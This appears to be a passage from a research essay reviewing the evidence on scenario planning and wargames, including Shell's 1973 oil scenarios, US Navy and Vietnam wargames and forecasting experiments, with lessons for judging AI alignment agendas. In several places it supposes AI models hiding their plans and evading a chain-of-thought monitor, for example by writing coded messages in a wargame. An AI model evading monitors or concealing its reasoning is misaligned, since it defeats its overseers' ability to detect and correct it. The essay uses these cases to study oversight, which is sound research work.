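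In two experiments by Parker and colleagues, users preferred computed scenarios that an algorithm had made simpler and more accurate by merging several uncertain inputs into one, but mainly when the merged inputs were similar in meaning. An AI version might merge chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms into "the cost of training a model", which is easy to understand, while merging chip prices with public trust in AI companies would probably confuse people. The experts the researchers interviewed found scenarios written by people most useful for working out what a problem involves. Preferences like these can help a designer make a tool that people will use, but people may prefer a tool that doesn't help them decide well.

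Self-assessments have the same weakness. Gökmen's review covers a 2013 experiment in which Meissner and Wulf asked business students to make strategic decisions. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses. That is a real improvement, because the description shouldn't affect the choice. However, traditional planning tools, such as listing a company's strengths and weaknesses, also reduced the bias, so part of the benefit may come from thinking through a decision in any orderly way. The students also rated their decisions more highly after using scenarios than after using the traditional tools, but these ratings are harder to interpret. In another study that Gökmen reviews, participants said a workshop had changed their understanding of a problem, but tests before and after found no significant improvement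 in the group's shared understanding.

### Scenarios as forecasting advice

Some researchers have treated scenarios as advice to forecasters, which makes accuracy easier to check. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, gave people past data and a computer model's forecasts. Some also received a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario or both. Scenarios made people more confident in their forecast ranges. In a similar 1987 experiment, Schnaars and Topol found that optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made people surer of their sales forecasts but did not make them more accurate.

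A later experiment measured the quality of decisions. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets and to divide a production capacity of 750 units among the products. Each student saw twenty weeks of past sales for each product. The researchers had generated these figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for every product was 125. One group saw only the sales figures. The other two also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

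Students' forecasts missed the right answer by an average of 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mild scenarios and 23.4 with strong ones. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. The researchers worked out how much variation in demand each student's answers implied, and only 6 of the 408 estimates were too high. The scenario groups also made worse production plans, with expected sales of 628 and 643 units, compared with 665 for the group without scenarios. When the researchers substituted the program's forecasts and made every plan use the full capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the poor forecasts probably caused the poor plans.

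People already tend to give too much weight to the latest figure when they extrapolate a series, and the scenarios made this worse. In the less noisy series, when the final week's sales were 10 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units and students with scenarios raised theirs by about 15. The students with scenarios seem to have relied on whichever one matched the latest sales and ignored the other. They still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts.

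The experiment was a slightly unfair test of scenarios. One pessimistic story described a dispute with a supplier that might halt production of a phone. A manager at a real company would be right to take that into account, but the researchers had fixed demand in advance, so any student who adjusted for the dispute moved away from the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens when scenarios contain no useful information, not that accurate and relevant scenarios make forecasts worse.

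Its finding about recent data is still a concern for people assessing alignment agendas. Suppose a team has just published an impressive interpretability result, and a reviewer reads one scenario in which the team's agenda succeeds and one in which it fails. The reviewer is supposed to give both some weight. If reviewers behave like the students, they will take the success scenario more seriously because it fits the latest news, and reading the pair will make them overreact to a single paper. Optimism may add to this, since Newby-Clark and colleagues found in 2000 that people predicting how long a task would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones.

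Putting opposite scenarios side by side can also distort how people judge each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a particular scenario came true. Seeing an opposite scenario as well made their forecasts more extreme and increased their confidence in them, though it should have made no difference. An assessor who estimates an agenda's benefit in several futures at once may therefore exaggerate the differences between them. This would particularly affect methods that depend on the largest differences, such as minimax regret.

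Language models can now write dozens of scenarios in an afternoon, so assessors may soon read many more than they used to. Participants in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment read at most two scenarios, and the freight experts saw at most four. Reading thirty might dilute the influence of each story, or it might give people more chances to find one that fits what they already believe.

### Asking for surprises

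Planners who ask for plausible scenarios instead of probable ones often expect the wording to make people consider more extreme futures. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether it does. They recruited 264 people online and showed them diagrams of the causes that might raise or lower UK house prices and deaths from Covid-19. Each participant saw current figures and then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "probable" ones.

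When people gave surprising high and low values for house prices, the average gap between the two was £174,000 with a simple diagram and £213,000 with a complex one. The current median price was £264,244. The corresponding gaps were £100,000 and £83,000 for plausible values, and £66,000 and £85,000 for probable values. Estimates of deaths were also most spread out in the "surprising" group, although a few enormous answers probably account for much of that. The difference between plausible and probable was small for house prices and not statistically significant for deaths. In a follow-up questionnaire, people seemed to understand the two words in much the same way.

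This undermines the idea that planners can avoid the problems of probability by asking about plausibility instead. Scenario scrutiny also relies on plausible scenarios, so if writers take "plausible" to mean "fairly likely", they may leave out the strange futures in which some agendas would matter most. Asking for surprising ways chain-of-thought monitoring could fail might produce a more useful list than asking for plausible ones.

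Still, the wider ranges partly reflect people following instructions, since anyone who tries to name a surprising house price will pick a more extreme one. Derbyshire and colleagues didn't test whether the wider ranges were more accurate or led to better decisions. Their participants also worked alone and weren't experts, whereas scenario planners usually bring specialists together to argue.

### Changed confidence, changed choices and better choices

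The table sorts the findings by what the researchers measured.

| What they measured | Findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Ranges widened for Schoemaker's students; confidence rose in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment and in studies of forecasting advice; the freight experts' average stayed the same | Ranges and ratings measure different things, and some of the studies had no control group |
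| Choices | The freight experts moved towards options that suited their scenario, and later towards flexible ones; Gong and colleagues' participants chose robust strategies more often | A change in choice may be for the worse |
| Quality of choices | Meissner and Wulf found less framing bias; Goodwin and colleagues found worse forecasts and production plans | The first result covers one kind of error, and the second comes from artificial data |

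There is reasonably good evidence that scenarios change people's choices. The evidence that the new choices are better is much weaker. It mostly measures reductions in framing errors, robustness within a model, or people's opinions of their own decisions. In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, where the right answers were known, people with scenarios did worse but still thought the scenarios had helped.

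Designing an experiment that avoids both main weaknesses is difficult. Goodwin and colleagues could mark every answer because they had invented the market, but its average demand was constant, so there were no future developments for a scenario to reveal. The freight experts faced real uncertainty, so a scenario could have taught them something important, but nobody will be able to mark their answers for decades. Assessing an alignment agenda is much more like the freight problem. A funder who ranks agendas differently after a workshop should therefore find out which scenario caused the change and check whether the reason for the change holds in the other scenarios.

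## Did scenario planning help the companies that used it?

Companies that planned with scenarios decades ago now know how their decisions turned out, whereas the freight experts will not know for many years. The most famous case is the oil company Shell, whose planners described an oil crisis before the one that began in October 1973. A book that Shell (2013) published to mark forty years of its scenarios lists the 1973 oil shock as a "scenario success". That label covers three claims, each with quite different evidence: that the planners saw the crisis coming, that Shell acted on what they saw, and that it made more money as a result.

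### What the planners expected

Since 1965 Shell had planned with forecasts that looked six years ahead and assumed steady growth. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), an account by the head of Shell's scenario team, says that studies in the late 1960s that looked further ahead cast doubt on steady growth, because demand for oil was rising fast enough to use up all spare production capacity. In 1971 the team offered managers four scenarios that were consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers did not know how to use them.

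The planners then worked out what each exporting country would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but couldn't usefully spend the extra money from pumping faster. Indonesia had a large population and many uses for money, but much less oil. Wack's team concluded that no exporter had both ample oil and a strong reason to sell it quickly, so the exporters would eventually hold back production and raise prices.

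In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil ran short in 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate prices. The B family assumed there would somehow be enough oil, mainly to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One B scenario needed three "miracles": huge discoveries in every region at once, governments happy to drain their reserves for the benefit of foreign consumers, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. By 1973 the planners had made the disruption part of their baseline, though they still didn't know when it would come or how far prices would rise.

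This was good analysis, even though its timing was off by two years. But by 1973 it was nearly a forecast, and others had made similar ones. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, mentions a BP study from around 1967 that predicted OPEC, the exporters' organisation, would restrict supply. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that other companies also warned governments about shortages. Analysts could evidently foresee the crisis without Shell's scenarios.

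### What Shell did about it

Wack acknowledges that in the months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The planners had assumed that because their audience was interested, it was also persuaded. They redesigned the 1973 scenarios around managers' own concerns, and Wack believes this worked much better. But he adds that the events of October soon convinced anyone who still doubted, so it is hard to separate the scenarios' effect from that of the crisis.

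Shell did make some changes that fit the scenarios. It warned the governments of oil-importing countries, gave its national companies more freedom to choose their own responses, and prepared for a deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected. Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning* adds that Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, used the scenarios to win support for equipment that turns heavy fuels into light ones. This is probably the best example because the reasoning leads directly to the decision, since power stations can switch from heavy fuel to coal when oil becomes expensive, but cars still need petrol, a light fuel.

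Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. Turnbull reports that Bretton Fosbrook questioned whether they affected Shell's operations and saw the method as a product of business schools more than of business history. Turnbull accepts that Wack and his allies built much of his reputation afterwards through self-promotion, but argues from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Wack had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the refinery decision also supports it, so it seems more likely than not that the scenarios changed something.

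Andersson argues that Shell also used scenarios to persuade governments, the public and its own managers that multinational oil companies still had a role to play. Turnbull describes Shell encouraging Britain to save energy partly to weaken the case for nationalising oil. Scenarios that persuaded people would have been useful to Shell even if they were poor guides to the future. The same is true of a scenario that an AI company publishes about its own safety research.

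### Whether it paid

The claim about profit is the weakest. Andersson notes that Western oil companies generally made spectacular profits from the price rise, so Shell's earnings would have gone up even without the scenarios. To credit the scenarios, someone would have to show that Shell did better than similar companies because of the refinery policy or another decision the scenarios had shaped. By the 1980s, Shell's own scenario writers no longer thought the industry had come through the oil crises successfully.

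The editors' introduction to Wack's article describes a second case. After the Iran–Iraq war broke out, other oil companies stockpiled oil, while Shell sold its surplus before a glut brought prices down. This is better evidence than the 1973 case because Shell did the opposite of its competitors and gained by it. But it is only one trade, and people remember it because it succeeded.

### Comparing users with non-users

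A stronger test would compare many companies that use scenarios with many that don't. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and found only one that compared companies' performance this way. In that study, Phelps and colleagues (2001) surveyed two British industries.

Of Britain's 28 water companies, 22 replied to the survey, and only 5 of those did no scenario planning. The companies that used scenarios tended to have rising returns on capital and worsening customer service, but the results were only weakly significant. With only five companies in the comparison group, an unusually bad year at one of them lowers the group's average by a fifth of that company's shortfall.

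The other industry was computer consultancy. Only 104 of roughly 2,000 firms used scenario planning, and Phelps and colleagues surveyed 50 that did and 50 that didn't. The users had significantly better profits and returns on capital. They also reported being more efficient internally, which surprised the researchers because scenarios are about events outside the firm. The scenario users may simply have been better-run firms, which could also explain their better financial results.

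The correlation could also arise because profitable firms can better afford to send their managers to a two-day scenario workshop. Suppose scenario planning has no effect on profits, and that 100 of 200 firms are profitable. If 30 of the profitable firms and 10 of the others use scenarios, a survey would find that 75% of users are profitable but only 44% of non-users. Firm size could also produce a correlation, because larger firms use scenarios more often and may have higher returns for other reasons.

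Reviewers tend to leave out these doubts when they repeat the finding. The Agency's bibliography mentions the five non-users and the weak significance, but its main text says only that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns in both industries. Gökmen lists poorer customer service among the unwanted effects of scenario planning, although the survey showed only a correlation.

Researchers could design a better study by recording which large firms used scenarios in one year, then comparing the profits of users and non-users seven years later. The later profits couldn't have paid for the earlier planning, so this design would rule out the simplest kind of reverse causation.

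Even a large difference in profits would be only modest evidence that scenarios had caused it. A firm that was rich and well managed at the start would probably still be so seven years later, and it would also have been more likely to have a good planning team. Firms that collapsed in the meantime would have no later profits to compare, so the study could miss any that scenarios had misled.

### What the reviews of effectiveness add

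Gökmen's review of 21 studies looked mainly at how scenarios affect the people who use them. Most of the studies gave participants a questionnaire before and after an exercise. For effects on company performance, the review could cite only Phelps and colleagues and a 2009 study by Visser and Chermack, which reported what scenario users thought the benefits were.

Marquitz and colleagues tested whether scenario workshops would help employees cope with change and loss in their organisation. The participants' grief increased instead, and the researchers suggested that the workshops may have ended too soon. In a study by Totin and colleagues, participants still reported changes in their behaviour a year later, but there was no sign that the workshops had affected policy.

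In *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) asked how scenario planning works, not whether it does. A realist synthesis looks for the hidden steps, or mechanisms, between an action and its result, and for the conditions those steps need. Their example is a security camera in a car park, which can't stop a thief but may make one worry about getting caught, or remind a driver to lock the car. For scenario planning, they collected 15 mechanisms, including memorable stories and having to state one's assumptions aloud, and 8 helpful conditions, including support from senior managers and enough time. They drew these from earlier writing and from three workshops that Frith had run in the English health service.

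A list of mechanisms like this is useful to someone designing a workshop. But it explains changes in managers' "mental models" (their working picture of how their business and its surroundings behave), and a new picture can be worse than the old one. One of the mechanisms, the conjunction fallacy, may shake managers out of their complacency but may also make them misjudge how likely a scenario is.

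They also quote an earlier review by Hodgkinson and Healey, which found that the evidence consisted mainly of "anecdotal case accounts authored by practitioners". The evidence had changed little by 2026, when *California Management Review* published a special issue on scenario planning. Its introduction, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), refers to the method's "proven advantages". It also says that scenarios vary widely in quality and that there are no standard objective criteria for judging them. The issue's four articles examine companies' climate reports, apply psychological research on intuition, work through two investment problems and describe an exercise at NASA. None of them compares how users and non-users of scenario planning performed.

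Wade and colleagues read the public climate reports of 24 large Australian companies and found that many treated scenario planning as a "box-ticking" exercise. Only some could point to a definite change in their investments or risk management. A survey that counted all 24 as users would probably underestimate what serious scenario planning can do, while one that counted only the companies that changed course would overestimate it by leaving out the exercises that failed.

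### Why success stories prove so little

Consultants and textbooks usually rely on individual cases to show that scenario planning helps companies. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, describe two of the best. In 2001 the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., gaining more than 3,500 shops in the United States. One of its four scenarios, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market and convinced managers that they needed retail locations. The other case is a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. After considering scenarios in which it couldn't rely on Enron for growth, it reduced its dependence and survived Enron's collapse in 2001. Phadnis and colleagues call both examples anecdotal, and ran their own workshops with freight experts because there was hardly any better evidence.

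The main problem with such cases is that successes are more likely to be published than failures. Suppose 100 companies each make a large decision after a scenario exercise, and 50 of the decisions turn out well by luck alone. If someone writes up one in five successes and one in fifty failures, readers will see ten successes and one failure. Companies have little reason to publicise a bad acquisition, and the consultants whose workshop inspired it have even less. Researchers occasionally report failures. Hodgkinson and Wright, for example, described their own unsuccessful attempt to help a company's senior managers, who found the scenarios so bleak that they avoided engaging with them. But readers can't work out a failure rate from these few reports.

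Outcomes also have many causes. Whether UPS made money on the purchase depended on the price it paid, how it ran the shops, and the growth of online shopping, among other things. The purchase is also a slightly odd example to cite in favor of scenario planning, because a single scenario seems to have decided it. Managers looking for a robust option would also have asked how 3,500 shops would do in the other three futures.

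The credit union is a more convincing case. The scenarios concerned one specific weakness, its dependence on a single company. Managers dealt with this before the collapse, and it is easy to see how that helped the credit union survive. But the weakness was obvious, and a competent auditor might have raised it without using scenarios.

### Is the benefit learning?

Many defenders of scenario planning say that critics have misunderstood its purpose. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's approach "has never really been about predicting the future". Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* draws on fifty years of experience with Shell and other organisations. He accepts that nobody can foresee the future with certainty, but says that scenarios can help to highlight opportunities and challenges. On this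 view, managers benefit because they understand their business better and notice change sooner.

This is a sensible aim, and it fits much of what Wack wrote about changing how managers saw the world. But it makes the 1973 story weaker evidence. People find that story impressive because the crisis came. If the benefit was learning, its arrival doesn't show that Shell's managers had learned anything, and Wack's figure of a third suggests that many hadn't.

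The claim about learning also needs some result that would count against it. In 2005, planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center began work on three scenarios, including one in which NASA would coordinate the work of private companies and other countries. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios in 2006, partly because many thought private human spaceflight unrealistic. The centre later formed partnerships with industry, and private companies now fly astronauts. Chermack and colleagues take this as evidence that scenarios can change an organisation even when its leaders reject them. The scenarios may have had that effect, but NASA might have formed the same partnerships anyway once private rockets were flying. If scenario planning counts as a success whether leaders accept or reject the scenarios, neither response can be evidence against it.

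It would count against the claim if managers did no better on a test of how their industry works, or if they learned just as much by spending the same two days on ordinary analysis. There is already a hint of the first result. Gökmen cites a study by Haeffner and colleagues in which workshops left people feeling more able to speak up and take part in decisions but had no effect on the measure of continuous learning.

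If scenario users reacted no sooner than their competitors when the event arrived, that would be the strongest evidence that scenario planning didn't help them. Historians could still check this for Shell. Wack says executives in 1973 were reluctant to stop building refineries and ordering tankers, so comparing when Shell and its rivals cut back on these would show who understood the situation first.

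### What carries over to research agendas

Shell's planners anticipated a crisis and were right about the main point. They worked inside the company and had access to its top managers, yet most of the organisation still carried on as before. An alignment researcher who correctly foresees that models will learn to hide their plans is usually in a weaker position, because the people who must adopt the solution often work for someone else. A theory of impact that goes straight from a good warning to a changed company therefore omits its most doubtful step, which is getting the company to act on the warning.

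Parts of Shell's method should transfer fairly well to assessing alignment agendas. Its planners got their best results by asking what each government would gain from pumping more oil, and a funder can similarly ask what a company would gain from paying for a chain-of-thought monitor. Shell also estimated how much it would regret preparing for a disruption that came 5 or 15 years late. The same exercise would be useful for an agenda that expects dangerous systems soon, because some of the agenda's tools might still be valuable after a long delay, while others would work only on models no longer in use.

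Shell's planners could count oilfields, refineries and barrels, and they knew roughly how long oilfields and refineries took to develop. Nobody has comparable figures for how a much more capable AI system will behave. Companies also regularly learn from their accounts whether a refinery is losing money, and managers can then sell it or run it differently. Even with decades of such accounts to study, researchers haven't established that scenario planning makes companies more profitable, so alignment researchers should not expect to learn quickly whether it helps them choose agendas.

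An agenda's early results with present models are a little like a company's early sales figures, and a funder should act on them. But the most important test, on far more capable systems, may come only once. Shell's planners got the timing wrong by two years, but the company could still adjust after October 1973. A team that plans to have a reliable monitor by 2030 and meets a dangerous system in 2028 may not be able to adjust.

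## Have wargames shown which plans would work?

Shell's planners worked out on paper what each oil-exporting government would want. In a wargame, someone plays the government and may do things the planners never thought of, which makes wargames the closest older practice to testing an alignment agenda by scenario. But in scenario scrutiny one writer supplies every side's moves, while a wargame has an opponent who is trying to make the plan fail.

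### How a wargame runs

*Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the US Defense Department usually runs a wargame. A specialist team designs a game about a problem that a sponsor, such as a military command, wants to understand. Players take roles on opposing sides, usually called Blue for the home side and Red for the enemy. Each side decides what to do, umpires rule on what happens, and the players respond. Some umpires are experts who use their own judgement, while others roll dice or look up the odds in a table. The organisers record the moves, review them and write a report for the sponsor.

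A game about chain-of-thought monitoring might have one team run an AI company, another run its rival, and a third play a model that tries to hide its plans. The company's team writes a monitoring policy, the model's team looks for a way to evade it, and the umpires decide whether the monitor catches the attempt. The umpires then announce that the rival will launch its product in three weeks, and the company's team must decide whether to keep a monitor that is causing delays. Because people make that decision under pressure, it is some evidence of how managers might behave. But the ruling on whether the monitor works is only the umpires' opinion, and playing the game doesn't make it more reliable.

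### The US Navy's games against Japan

Officers at the US Naval War College played wargames throughout the period between the world wars. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the naval analyst Norman Friedman explains that the College finished every year with a "Big Game" lasting a month, in which the players usually tried out some or all of the Navy's plan for fighting Japan.

In the 1933 game, the whole American fleet left Hawaii to establish a base in the western Pacific, about 7,000 miles from home. According to the Naval War College staff's analysis, *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933), the fleet surprised the Japanese side by turning south and sailed undisturbed for a week. The Japanese side then found it, and two night attacks left three battleships sunk or crippled, 12 heavy cruisers sunk or damaged, and more than 30 destroyers lost. The supply ships escaped only by luck. The attackers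 lost nearly three-quarters of their destroyers, but the damaged American ships were 3,200 miles from Pearl Harbor and had no secure base for repairs.

Captain Wilbur Van Auken, who wrote the analysis, compared this result with games since 1927. The designers had given the fleet faster supply ships, which let it sail at close to 14 knots instead of 10 or 11, but its losses were about the same. He thought the American public would not support an expedition so likely to fail. According to Friedman, the evaluator's comments led the head of the Navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war into the one the Navy carried out successfully in 1943–45.

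This is probably the best case for wargames, because a repeated result changed a plan and the new plan worked. But the games probably shared many of their rules, so if the umpires' tables exaggerated torpedo damage, they may have done so every year. Van Auken also doubted some of the assumptions and thought no more than half of the navy would really be available. Even the American plan was partly a product of the game, because Ernest King, who later led the Navy in the Second World War, agreed to play a different plan when his own wouldn't have made an interesting game.

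Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the Pacific Fleet, told students in 1960 that so many people had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A fuller version in *War Games* (2013) makes an exception for Japan's kamikaze tactics. Another Hoover Institution essay calls the quotation part of a myth and notes that the traditional Navy often dismissed the games. The remark is also little evidence that the games could predict the war. If each of 30 games had an independent one-in-ten chance of resembling the real war, there would be a 96% chance that at least one did, but an officer in 1935 wouldn't have known which one to believe.

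Historians disagree about why the games were valuable. Jon Scott Logel, a professor of wargaming at the College, argues in a further essay for the Hoover Institution that they succeeded by training officers to make decisions under uncertainty, not by predicting events. The Navy's summary of *Winning a Future War* (Friedman 2018) gives more weight to the decisions the games shaped, particularly on naval aviation and the war plan. Both effects may be real, but they support different claims. Trained officers would have fought better under almost any plan. Similarly, an AI company's managers might handle a crisis better after rehearsing one, whether or not the company's interpretability research works.

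### Midway and the disputed umpire

Japan's navy rehearsed its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, aboard the battleship *Yamato* on 1–4 May 1942. In the usual account, a player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire's dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other Japanese carriers.

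Writers often tell this as a story about arrogance. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, and the umpire ruled it "impossible". Rob Doane, the curator, is more sympathetic in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and hit nothing, and dive bombers did the damage. Ugaki therefore had good reason to think the dice had produced a very unlikely result. Doane also points out that the story depends on one witness, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida, and that historians have disproved several of his other claims about the war.

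Matthew Caffrey, a professor of wargaming, accepts that Ugaki was right about the B-17s, but thinks he should still have asked whether Japan could win if the Americans struck first. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a hobbyist's blog post, quotes and rejects this criticism. According to the post, the games led to an order for Vice Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships in case American carriers appeared. If that is right, the planners did learn something from the games, contrary to the games' reputation.

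Umpires can also err by trusting a game too much. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* says Japanese officers between the wars came to use insights from games as evidence. Suppose a player in an AI game says the model gets past its monitor by writing coded messages, and the umpire knows that similar models did this badly in experiments. The umpire could reasonably reject the move, but the company would still need to know what to do if a model got past the monitor another way.

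### The Vietnam games that nobody acted on

The Pentagon's SIGMA games, played from 1962 to 1967, are a more impressive case of foresight. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that American bombing failed to end the war in game after game, even though the players, rules and scenarios changed. The first game, in 1962, produced the warning that American troops sent to such a conflict "will be there for some time".

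The game of 6–9 April 1964 had three teams of about 15 players each. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers two moves, with "free adjudication", meaning that umpires used their judgement instead of fixed rules. Harold Ford, who worked on intelligence estimates at the CIA, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that North Vietnam kept up its pressure on the South in the game despite heavy bombing. The American team then had to choose between escalating, which might bring China into the war, and backing down, which would lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained furiously that somebody had rigged the game.

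LeMay's complaint had some merit, because the game had no fixed rules for what bombing achieves and its result depended heavily on the umpires' beliefs about how much North Vietnam would endure. Those beliefs turned out to be right, but nobody could have proved them in April 1964.

The games had little visible effect on policy. *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013) records that on 14 April, five days after the game ended, LeMay and the head of the Marine Corps urged the government to expand operations in Vietnam immediately. Ford knew of no effect on planning, and Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached President Johnson. The games did make two senior officials, CIA director John McCone and under-secretary of state George Ball, less confident in bombing. The United States began sustained bombing early in 1965, and North Vietnam won the war ten years later.

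The Hoover Institution also says the games correctly predicted the dates when the bombing began and when Marines landed at Da Nang. But organisers who have to put dates on many events will sometimes be right by luck, and a correct starting date doesn't show whether the bombing will succeed.

According to Ford, a small group under Robert Johnson of the State Department reached much the same conclusion without a game. In early 1964 the group spent about two weeks studying whether bombing would work, and decided that it would not. Its report had no effect either. Washington may therefore have learned little from the SIGMA games that a few well-informed officials couldn't have written down. The games are good evidence that players can foresee how a plan will fail, but weaker evidence that a game was needed to foresee it.

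### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, an unnamed power in the Middle East. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue, the US side, couldn't intercept them. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American warships in the simulation.

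The controllers refloated the ships and restarted play. They also restricted Red, for instance by making it expose its air defences. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and Blue went on to win.

The organisers had a practical reason to restart, since thousands of troops were waiting for live exercises that needed a fleet. But once they restricted Red, Blue's victory couldn't show that its plan would survive an unrestricted opponent. The first result wasn't conclusive either, because it depended on how the computer represented missiles and ships' defences. The United States invaded Iraq the following March, but Iraq made no comparable attack on the fleet, so the war didn't test Van Riper's tactics.

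### The games that nobody remembers

As with the success stories about scenario planning, people remember these four cases because of what happened next or the dispute that followed. To find out how often wargames are right, a researcher would need a list of all the games on some subject, with what the players concluded in each and what actually happened.

GAO's findings suggest that nobody could easily compile such a list for the Pentagon. The central repository of wargames is incomplete because most organisations don't have to contribute to it. Several wargaming officials had never heard of it, and others wrongly believed it had closed. Some results go unrecorded. The department agreed to GAO's ten recommendations, which included better management of this data.

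GAO also found ten sets of guidance on running a good wargame that share 13 principles. Following these principles may well improve a game, but GAO audited how the department manages wargames and did not measure whether the games lead to better decisions. Officials told GAO that wargames "are not predictive" and that no single game should justify a major decision.

They also described how a game can go wrong before anyone plays it, if the designer chooses unrealistic assumptions or makes a particular conclusion almost certain. One command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it was selling. An AI company running a game about its own safety plan would have a similar interest in the result. Heath and Lane (2019), in *Science-Based Scenario Design*, found that the scenarios behind political and strategic decisions often have opaque methods and unsupported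 assumptions, which would make this kind of bias hard to spot.

### Do players behave like the people they play?

Specialists have long been cautious about using games for prediction. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, listed validation methods among the topics that still needed research. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, wrote that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game produces understanding. The wargame designer Phillip Pournelle told Seapower (2023) that a single well-designed game predicts "'a' future, not 'the' future". On this view, games are good for generating hypotheses, which other methods then have to test.

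Experiments suggest that role-play can sometimes do better than that. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green asked people to predict the decisions made in six real conflicts. People using unaided judgement were right 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

Green and J. Scott Armstrong then tested whether people could get the same benefit by imagining themselves in each role. In *Role thinking* (2011), naval postgraduate students who did this predicted 31% of decisions correctly and less experienced students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts scored 60%. A lone writer who asks what each government or company would do next is doing something close to role thinking, so these results are a warning for scenario scrutiny.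 Giving the roles to different people might improve the answers considerably.

The experiments used ordinary human disputes, and participants picked from a short list of decisions. An AI crisis would have no such list. People may be able to play a chief executive worried about a competitor, but it is much less clear that anyone can play a system more capable than themselves.

### Structured techniques and forecasts

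Intelligence agencies also use step-by-step procedures, called structured analytic techniques, to make analysts' reasoning more careful. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists the possible explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested this technique in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Fifty analysts worked on a probability problem with known correct answers, and half of them used the technique, which they had just learned. These analysts were better than the others at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. A statistical correction helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then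 averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

The result shows that a procedure can make reasoning more orderly without making the conclusions more accurate, but a test on one artificial problem can't settle whether the technique helps with real intelligence problems, let alone whether other techniques do. Averaging may help less in scenario workshops, where people who have all just read the same vivid story may share its mistakes.

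In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose using forecasts to supplement scenario planning and red-team analysis, not replace them. Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026) summarises a similar proposal to combine forecasting with wargames in defence organisations. A related method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts.

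Combining wargames with forecasting is sensible because players might discover possibilities that forecasters would never have thought to ask about, such as a company switching off its monitor to meet a launch date. Forecasters could then estimate how likely this is, which a single game can't show. To find out whether the game helped, a researcher could give a report of it to a random half of the forecasters and compare the two groups' scores once the answers were known.

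### Role-play about AI

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys methods for exploring AI's future and finds that none predicts it reliably. Avin thinks role-play and other methods that bring participants together may be the most promising, if they are realistic and use data well. This work led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams represent governments and AI companies as the technology advances.

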